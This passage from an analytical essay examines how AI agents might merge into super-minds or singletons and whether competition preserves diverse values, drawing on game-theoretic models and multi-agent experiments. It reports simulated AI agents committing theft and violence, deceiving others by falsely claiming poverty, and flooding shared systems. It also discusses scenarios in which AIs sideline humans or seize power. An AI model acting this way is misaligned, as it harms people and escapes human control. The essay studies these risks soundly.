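Here P_i(o) is the probability that member *i* gives to outcome *o*, the weights β_i sum to 1, and Z rescales the results so that they also sum to 1. A member benefits if its average satisfaction is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

In one example, two agents, A and B, have equal weights and the same favourite outcome, but each has a second choice that the other dislikes. B's probabilities mirror A's, so both gain or lose by the same amount.

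| | Shared favourite | A's second choice | B's second choice | A's average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close agreement: A alone | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 |
| Close agreement: merged | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |
| Weak agreement: A alone | 50% | 45% | 5% | −0.856 |
| Weak agreement: merged | 62.5% | 18.75% | 18.75% | −1.145 |

In both cases the merger makes the shared favourite more likely and the second choices less likely. On balance, this benefits the agents that already agreed on nearly everything, but not the others.

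Lee and colleagues prove that a merger can't benefit all its members if there are only two possible outcomes and the members disagree, or if the members average their probabilities instead of multiplying them. Averaging amounts to letting a randomly chosen member dictate, which can be terrible for the rest. Ngo's voting rule, which draws a vote at random, encourages honesty but has much the same drawback. Some sets of agents can't form a whole that benefits them all, whatever weights they use.

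The most worrying theorem, which concerns deeper nesting, shows that an agent can gain from joining a larger whole even though one of its own parts loses. For example, a company of humans and AIs might benefit from a merger that made its human members worse off, and counting the companies that benefited would not reveal that harm.

The theory describes one choice at a time and leaves out threats, resources and the option to leave. It therefore shows which mergers would benefit all the agents involved, but agents might also accept harmful ones out of fear.

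### Super-minds and mind cancer

Beren Millidge describes super-minds made of many AI minds joined together, which depend on close communication. Humans can't merge this way because speech and writing carry too little information, but AIs could exchange thoughts directly. The parts of a super-mind could then become as specialised as liver cells. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes as plausible a related path in which many agents with roughly human abilities coordinate in complex structures. People might design these structures deliberately, or they might emerge from markets for AI services.

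Millidge is fairly hopeful about what a super-mind would value, because it has to attract members. A single AI that took over the world might care about paper clips because of a mistake in its training, but an agent with no interest in paper clips would not join a super-mind that cared about nothing else. Values that many agents could accept would therefore spread. He models this on liberalism, which lets people with different beliefs work together and helped liberal societies outcompete most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

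One commenter pointed out that a super-mind that wanted paper clips could still make an attractive offer to a newcomer that wanted staples. If the newcomer had 1 per cent of the bargaining power, the merged mind could care 99 per cent about paper clips and 1 per cent about staples, and both might gain. The merged mind's values would then reflect its members' power more than the values they shared.

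The cake calculation shows that the outcome depends heavily on the form of the bargain. If the merged mind's values were linear, so that each extra paper clip or staple counted as much as the last, and both took the same resources to make, a 1 per cent weight on staples would produce no staples. With logarithmic values, staples would get 1 per cent of the output. If the mind controlled all the sun's energy and gave humans a weight of only one in a million, they would receive about two thousand times the sunlight that reaches the Earth under logarithmic values, but could get nothing under linear ones.

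A super-mind would also have to keep its parts working for the whole. Millidge uses the term "mind cancer" for the failure in which a part begins to reproduce for its own benefit, as a cancer cell does. In a mind with a million equal parts, a single rogue part whose copies doubled every month would match the others in number in 20 months if nobody stopped it. Aligning the parts with the whole would protect the mind against this.

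This defence could be dangerous for the members. A system that removed every part with purposes of its own would also remove parts that had good reason to resist, including any humans who objected to how the super-mind treated them. The better the defence worked, the harder it would be for mistreated members to change the super-mind from inside.

### When everyone joins

Voluntary merger would produce a singleton if joining stayed attractive until no agents remained outside, which Millidge thinks is quite possible. A super-mind may have more to offer new members as it grows, and a world that reached a single mind would probably stay that way.

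The last agents to join might have little choice. Suppose ten equally powerful agents merge one at a time, and their powers add. The first few can bargain over what the merged mind will value, because it needs them. Once six have joined, the remaining four can't match it even by uniting, so it can offer them much worse terms. Every agent would have consented, but some only because refusing had become dangerous.

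Growth could stop earlier if large groups are harder to run. In a model of firms in *Organizing Intelligence* (November 2026), twelve specialists produce 59.5 units of output in separate firms with one skill each, 165.3 in two balanced firms of six, and 158.9 in one merged firm of twelve. Combining different skills therefore raises output a lot in this model, but putting everyone in the same firm then lowers it a little. Once the ability to coordinate passes a threshold, returns to size increase instead. A superintelligence, as the paper defines it, would be above that threshold.

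Present systems seem to be well below it. *Organizing Intelligence* cites work by Cemri and colleagues from 2025 in which teams of language models failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks because the agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing work over or failed to check results. More recently, researchers at OpenAI found that agents trained together easily settle into working separately instead of dividing the labour. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) found that agents in large open populations could write eloquent posts but could not sustain discussions among several parties. These failures make super-minds unlikely in the near future, but they are little evidence about agents built to share their thoughts.

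A merger could also be temporary. Millidge mentions slime moulds, whose cells live separately, gather into one body to reproduce and then disperse. AI minds could likewise merge for one project and separate afterwards, but only if each could take back its resources and had not become too specialised to survive alone, as liver cells are. The rules for leaving would therefore matter at least as much as the rules for joining.

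### The mitochondrion's position

Audrey Tang hopes that humans could become lasting parts of larger agents through symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms merge into a new one. In her conversation with plex, she gives the example of the mitochondrion, which descends from a free-living bacterium that came to live inside another cell. She argues that the mitochondrion still has agency in some sense, although the outer cell now represents it in the wider world. Elsewhere, Tang cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that wheat domesticated the farmers who grew it, and takes this as a sign that a slower community can align a faster one.

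plex expects the competition that wears away care for humans to break such partnerships too. Human parts would be "an unnecessary appendage", and the larger agents that dropped them would win. Even if people survived, they would matter only as much as the larger agents found convenient.

Both of Tang's examples involve a weaker partner that the stronger one needs. Farmers needed wheat for food, and mitochondria supply most of the energy that animal cells use. An AI that could build its own power stations would not need humans in this way. Mitochondria have also survived inside the cell, but they have lost nearly all their original genes and can no longer live outside it. Symbiogenesis could likewise keep humans alive for a very long time without leaving them much freedom.

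Tang's practical proposal gives people more control than a mitochondrion has. She would start with communities that use today's AI to coordinate better, and build up to local stewards, which she calls Kamis after the spirits of Japanese tradition. Decisions would stay at the lowest level that can handle them, a principle called subsidiarity, which she associates with the political economist Elinor Ostrom. If two communities disagreed, they would settle it one level up, and never at the top. Tang thinks this also makes ethics easier, because working out what is right for one community is a far smaller problem than working it out for everyone.

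Ngo's earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, gives some support to local decisions. He warns that organisations decay when every part has a say in everything, and suggests clear boundaries around what each part may decide. plex worries that each local decision could look good to the community that made it while the system as a whole drifted into something nobody wanted, with no steward responsible for noticing.

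The two also disagree about whether limited AIs could compete in the market. Tang compares unlimited AI to Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Countries agreed to phase it out before good replacements were cheap, and the deadline made companies develop them. plex replies that replacing Freon cost its makers little, and that nobody has held back a technology with economic and military value close to AI's. plex has the stronger case here, because a company could keep profiting from dropping the limits until it lost control. But both agree that some shared defence is necessary, and Tang accepts that stewards who tend their communities would lose to a ruthless outsider that nobody could punish.

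Ngo offers a different reason why a growing agent might keep its weaker parts. *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's earlier goals as subagents that made bargains before the agent became more intelligent. A later self could easily break those bargains, but it would then have to expect still later selves to break the bargains it makes. Keeping them also usually takes only a small share of the later self's far greater resources, just as an adult can easily grant a child's wish. If humans were among the earliest members of a larger mind, the same loyalty might protect them.

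This resembles vertical reciprocity, with successors in place of stronger neighbours. It has a similar gap, since an agent that expected never to change again would have no successor to fear. It also doesn't apply to an AI that never made a bargain with humans.

### Trees and overlapping groups

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) foresee a much looser kind of nesting, in which agents split into copies, give each copy part of a problem and then recombine the results. A copy that ran into difficulty could start its own smaller society, which would dissolve once it had found the answer. People would move among many groups of humans and AIs each day, directing several agents in one group and working beside agents in another.

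The paper's evidence comes from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. When developers reward models only for correct answers, the models begin to write out debates among several points of view, and strengthening this habit makes them more accurate. This supports the claim that argument improves thinking. But one model writes every side of these debates, and the sides have no interests of their own, so the finding doesn't show whether agents with separate interests would recombine so easily.

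Evans and colleagues rely on institutions more than on the character of each agent to keep order. A court works because the judge, the lawyers and the jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. A labour department's AI might check a company's hiring system for bias, and an AI in the courts might check one used by the government. The plan includes humans in these institutions, but the paper doesn't explain what would stop a group without humans from outperforming one that included them, which is plex's main concern.

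The looser arrangement answers an objection to super-minds. One commenter on Millidge's talk complained that people tend to imagine such minds as strict trees, in which every person belongs to one group and every group to one larger group. Modern people belong to many overlapping groups, such as a family, an employer, a profession and a church. The commenter thought that they benefit greatly from this and that forcing them into a tree would do harm.

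A small calculation supports the complaint. Suppose each group has an independent 10 per cent chance of treating its members badly. Someone under three layers of a tree has a 27 per cent chance of living under at least one bad group, and can't escape it without leaving the whole tree. Someone who belongs to three overlapping groups, any one of which can meet their needs, is trapped only if all three are bad, and the chance of that is 0.1 per cent. The advantage of overlapping groups shrinks if one group controls something essential, such as electricity, or if the same AI runs all three.

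Groups have less hold on members who also belong to other groups. A cell cooperates with its body partly because it has nowhere else to go, while a member with other options can leave when the group needs a sacrifice, or pass its secrets to a rival. If this made tightly bound super-minds stronger, they could outcompete the looser groups that protected people better. The success of liberal societies, where people commonly belong to many groups, suggests that looser groups can win. But those societies needed their citizens' work and loyalty, and had to offer them something in return.

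## Whether different values survive

The success of liberal societies suggests that competition can favour groups that tolerate different values. But competition could also leave only one way of life, even in a society that nobody rules.

### How competition can strip values away

Scott Alexander makes the best-known argument that competition can eliminate values in his essay *Meditations on Moloch*. When agents compete hard for one thing, some can get ahead by giving up something else they value. The others must then copy them or disappear. Once everyone has done the same, nobody is ahead any more, but the sacrificed value is gone. No agent could have prevented this alone, even though all of them may regret it.

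Alexander imagines rats that reach an empty island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. Eventually their number reaches ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and the rats that give up art to look for food start to leave more young. If half the rats are artists at that point, and artists leave 5 per cent fewer young per generation than the others, about 59 artists remain after 100 generations and only one after 180. An AI that copied itself once a day would go through 180 generations in six months.

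Alexander argues that four things have slowed this process among humans. Humans have had periods of plenty, like the rats' first years on the island. Bodies have limits, so even a slave owner gains nothing by starving his workers. Firms and politicians often have to satisfy customers, workers and voters to win. And people can coordinate, through laws or social pressure, to forbid the worst sacrifices.

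He expects technology to weaken all four. Agents that copy themselves can quickly use up any surplus, and machines don't tire as bodies do. A coffee plantation that must attract workers has a reason to treat them decently, but it loses that reason when it buys robots. Coordination fails if one agent has more power than everyone else combined.

Nintil's *slaying alexanders moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness, and that the outlook improves a great deal if agents are only 95 per cent selfish. Suppose each of 1,000 agents can spend 40 on a filter that makes every agent, including the buyer, better off by 1. A completely selfish agent refuses, because it would pay 40 to gain 1. A 95 per cent selfish agent, which values each other agent's gain at a twentieth of its own, counts the total benefit as about 51 and pays. If all the agents pay, each ends up 960 better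 off.

This answer is good if the agents' motives stay fixed, but weaker if the richest agents make the most copies of themselves, because an agent that doesn't pay ends up 40 richer than those that do. Concern for others would then become rarer over time, unless the agents that paid could identify those that didn't and exclude them from the benefits.

### Hawks, doves and plankton

Beren Millidge's reply to Alexander starts from the enormous variety of plankton. Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere, so by Alexander's reasoning one perfect species should have displaced all the others. Millidge gives several reasons why this hasn't happened. Energy that an organism spends on one ability is not available for another, the returns to any ability diminish, and each new species creates opportunities for others.

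Millidge puts most weight on frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy becomes less successful as it becomes more common. When one species is very successful, all the others benefit from specialising in countering it. He sees this as the large-population version of weaker agents uniting against a leader.

The hawk–dove game from evolutionary biology shows how it can keep a mixture stable. Suppose that pairs of agents meet over a block of computing power worth 20. Hawks always fight for it, and doves never do. A hawk takes the whole block from a dove, and two doves share it equally. Two hawks fight, with an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers damage of 50, so each averages (20 − 50)/2 = −15. The average results depend on how many hawks there are:

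| Share of hawks | Average for a hawk | Average for a dove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.5 | 9 |
| 40% | 6 | 6 |
| 70% | −4.5 | 3 |

If agents with better results make more copies of themselves, hawks spread when they are rare and decline when they are common. The population settles at 40 per cent hawks and returns there after a disturbance. In general, if the prize is worth V and the loser suffers damage C, the stable share of hawks is V/C when C is larger than V.

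This mixture is stable, but it is a worse outcome than a population of doves, because every agent averages 6 instead of 10. It also depends on the loser of a fight being badly hurt. If losing a fight took away only 10, hawks would do better than doves at every mixture, and the doves would disappear. An AI that could restore itself from a backup might lose little in a fight, so the balance that protects variety among animals could be weaker among AIs.

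Differences in rank also change the result. If agents can see which of them is stronger, and the stronger always wins, the best rule is to fight when stronger and give way when weaker. Hawks and doves both do worse than agents that follow this rule, so everyone adopts it and nobody fights. In this simple model, equal agents keep a variety of behaviour but fight constantly. The average result rises to 10 when agents are ranked, but if the ranks never change, the strongest agent gets every prize it contests and the weakest gets none.

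### Strategy, values and care

Agents can differ in strategy while sharing the same values. Hawks and doves want the same block of computing power and differ only in how they try to get it. The stable mixture doesn't require two kinds of agent, because a population of identical agents that each fought in a random 40 per cent of their contests would have the same average results. Plankton species likewise differ in shape and chemistry, but selection in every species favours whatever leaves more descendants.

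Millidge's case for values therefore also depends on the claim that competition produces cooperation, which in turn produces values. Animals with friends get help when in trouble. Curiosity makes animals explore, anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes much more powerful than the rest. Human cultures turned such drives into ideas like honour, justice and charity, which helped large groups work together. AIs that needed one another might develop something similar.

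He thinks this happens only under certain conditions. The agents must have roughly equal power, or the strongest can ignore the rest. They must also be able to gain from trade, communicate well, and remember how others have behaved. And they must be unable to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, so that they rely on general rules such as "do not steal". The equal-power condition favours an egalitarian society. The last condition might fail in either kind of society, since superhuman agents could be clever enough to judge each case separately.

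Commenters on his talk doubted that the results would include much that humans care about. One argued that evolution could have solved the same problems with very different drives, producing tool-using social animals whose instincts differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Another pointed out that companies have reputations and make agreements, which helps people coordinate, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. AIs might similarly trust one another and form alliances that have no place for humans, or for any being that could enjoy them.

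A third commenter thought that selfish agents that adapt and copy themselves quickly could easily exploit humans, who tend to cooperate even when it doesn't serve their interests. This habit works well while people deal only with other people. Cooperation among AIs might develop only after humans had lost.

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety, distinguishes cooperation based on care from cooperation based on habit or calculation. An agent that cooperates by calculation will betray its partner as soon as it would benefit from doing so. One that cooperates by habit may take slightly longer to notice the opportunity. Byrnes doesn't think habit offers much protection, because people easily change their habits when circumstances change, as when they learn to walk differently in high heels. Only an agent that cares about its partner for the partner's own sake has a reason to stay loyal, and Byrnes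 wants only this kind of friendship to survive.

The kings that spared the shared pool only until the last round are a small example of cooperation without care. Byrnes similarly argues that a capable AI could do without curiosity and play because it could work out when exploring was useful.

Millidge mostly agreed with the criticism. He claims only that competition can produce good values, as he thinks it did in human evolution, and he accepts that cooperation among AIs might leave humans out. He also doubts that removing competition would help, because he expects values to drift randomly, and mostly for the worse, when nothing selects among them. His argument gives good reason to think that competition need not make all agents behave alike, but much less reason to expect any particular value to survive.

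### How many agents hold power

A value can also disappear before competition has any effect, if none of the agents with power happens to hold it. If a fraction p of possible power-holders have some rare outlook, and N of them are chosen independently, the chance that at least one has it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If one agent in 10,000 holds a particular outlook, the chance that at least one agent in a society holds it is 0.05 per cent with five large agents and about 10 per cent with a thousand equal ones.

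Forethought estimates the best number of power-holders partly through a model of this kind. Its "bodhisattvas" are rare agents that want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. "Easygoers" want a pleasant life in our galaxy and care little about the rest. When space is auctioned, the easygoers bid for the Milky Way and its neighbours, so distant galaxies stay cheap. If B bodhisattvas and R rivals then buy those galaxies, the bodhisattvas get a share of B/(B + R).

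The table assumes that one power-holder in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The last column adds "destroyers", who make up one in 100,000 and can each ruin everything for everyone.

| Power-holders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva | Bodhisattvas' average share | Average share with destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 43% | 39% |
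| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | practically 0% |

Adding power-holders helps until the society probably has a bodhisattva. After that, further additions mainly raise the chance of a destroyer. Forethought considers it rather unlikely that one agent could do so much damage, since the others would probably foresee and prevent it.

The model relies on secure property and trade. A rare agent gets its distant galaxies only if stronger agents respect its purchase and most of them don't want those galaxies themselves. If one power-holder in ten were a rival for those galaxies, the bodhisattvas' average share would stay at or below 0.1 per cent, however many power-holders there were. Many AIs might be rivals, because an agent that always wants more computing power has a use for every galaxy. The proportion of bodhisattvas is also very uncertain, and Forethought's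 rough estimates for living humans range from one in four to one in a million.

Rivals could still agree to contribute to something they all value a little. Suppose each agent values a unit spent on a shared good at a fraction m of a unit spent on its own private aim. If all N agents contribute one unit, each gives up 1 and gains N·m, so each at least breaks even when N is at least 1/m. A thousand equals could sustain a good that each values at a thousandth of its private aim, while five large agents would have to value it at a fifth. But a thousand agents would find it much harder than five to reach such an agreement and make everyone contribute.

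Forethought acknowledges that people who seized power together would probably be much more alike than the randomly chosen humans its estimate assumes. AI agents could be even more alike. If 10,000 agents ran on ten models, and all copies of a model had the same outlook, the society would have only ten independent chances of including the rare outlook. The probability of including it would fall from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

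### Many agents, few minds

Anthropic found conformity among copies of Claude in its experiments of August 2026. In an early version of a test in which groups of agents built a game, 30 agents started work at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their separate branches of the program the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Ecologists measure variety by squaring each type's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. By this measure, even if the other 12 agents all chose different names, the group's choices had less variety than three equally common names would.

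The conformity extended to creative work. Agents in a writers' workshop could write about anything, but several of them, in several separate runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, agents had to build something impressive and could discuss their plans with one another. More than half still chose either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

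Agents that all behave alike can also exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic gave agents jobs to run on a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A more varied population might have included some agents that waited or tried another method.

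A shared taste in names and titles does not prove shared values. Copies can also pursue opposite goals when given different instructions. Anthropic's three agents fought over which programming language to use, but they still thought of many of the same tricks. Instructions can give copies different aims without giving them different judgement, and a society may need independent judgement to notice that a popular value is mistaken. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models, though still less than people in the same situation.

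### Five towns of ten agents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared societies of copies with a mixed society. The study ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents in roles such as scientist, engineer and conflict mediator. In each of four towns, all the agents used the same model, with a different model for each town. The fifth town had a mixture of the four models. The agents could move among more than 40 places, talk, trade, write and vote, and they died if they ran out of energy. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the software allowed all three. Any agent could make a proposal at the town hall, and it passed if 70 per cent of votes were in favour.

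The towns ended very differently. The crime figures come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a shorter report by the company that built the simulation.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

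The Claude town was the most peaceful and had almost no dissent. Over 15 days, its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 per cent were in favour. Emergence AI calls this a "rubber-stamp dynamic". The agents may have settled their disagreements before voting, but they also used only 5 of the 20 labels available for describing relationships, such as rival or best friend, while the mixed town used 12. The Claude town also had the most confirmed cases of deception, mainly agents that falsely claimed to have no credits when begging for them.

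The mixed town had the most debate, but seven of its ten members died. Two agents running on Gemini committed 91 per cent of the offences that Akkil and colleagues traced to individuals there. Everyone survived in the Gemini town, which was more violent, so violence alone doesn't explain the deaths.

Some models also behaved differently when they lived with other models. Offences made up 4.6 per cent of the Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, while the two in the mixed town committed three offences in 8,168 actions. Emergence AI presents this as peaceful agents learning coercion from their neighbours, but three offences are weak evidence for that. The change among the Grok agents is much larger and suggests that agents may lose some of their initial differences in a mixed society.

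Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same general pattern, but their figures come from one run of each, and they used cheaper models instead of each company's best. The towns are most useful as a counterexample to the idea that equal power is enough to produce disagreement, since every agent had one vote and none could command the others. Without disagreement, a rule that requires 70 per cent approval has no minority to protect.

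### Tolerance and uniformity from the top

If competition destroys values, an authority strong enough to limit competition could save them. Alexander himself reaches this conclusion. He compares a society without these competitive traps to a garden, and wants a "Gardener" that has human values and power over the whole universe. On the rats' island, a ruler that reserved half the food for artists would stop the artists' decline at once.

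In the hawk–dove game, if a ruler fined hawks 10 for every contest they entered, doves would do better than hawks at any mixture of the two. The hawks would disappear, and the average result would rise from 6 to 10. The society would have fewer strategies, but its members could use what they no longer lost in fights to live in different ways. Enforcing tolerance of many values therefore requires forbidding some methods, such as theft or unlimited copying.

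The ruler also has to have authority over everyone who competes. A protected community in a competitive world can lose to outsiders, give up its values to keep pace with them, or devote more and more of its resources to defence. Five large agents that each protected different ways of life would still face this choice as they competed with one another, unless defence took few resources or they all accepted limits on their rivalry.

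Alexander defends monarchy by arguing that a king has already won every competition and is free to care about other things. Readers objected that real kings must constantly compete for the support of generals and officials. An AI that ruled through loyal copies of itself would come closer to his description. But everything would then depend on the ruler's outlook, and a view held by one agent in 10,000 would have a 0.01 per cent chance of being the ruler's. If the ruler could also keep its goals from changing, its rules about what to permit or ban might last for millions of years.

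A tolerant ruler could let its subjects live by rare values but give them few resources to put toward those values. In Forethought's model, agents with rare values matter because they own galaxies. A subject with the same values might be free to praise them and practise them at home while the ruler used the galaxies for something else. Forethought adds that people without power may lack the AI labour to develop their ideas, or may be afraid to press them on those they depend on.

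A sole ruler might also hear only from flatterers. Forethought thinks that equals who argue with each other would reflect better, and that most of this benefit comes from having ten to a hundred power-holders instead of one. A ruler could partly make up for the lack of equals by telling its AIs to make the best case for every known set of values and to invent millions more. Forethought guesses that between one in ten and one in 10,000 power-holders would want to do this.

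Equals can also impose uniformity without a ruler. Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. Even if every citizen hates the system, each obeys for fear of the others. To end the shocks, they would all have to stop at once, and anyone who suggested this would be killed, whereas a king who disliked the shocks could end them with one order.
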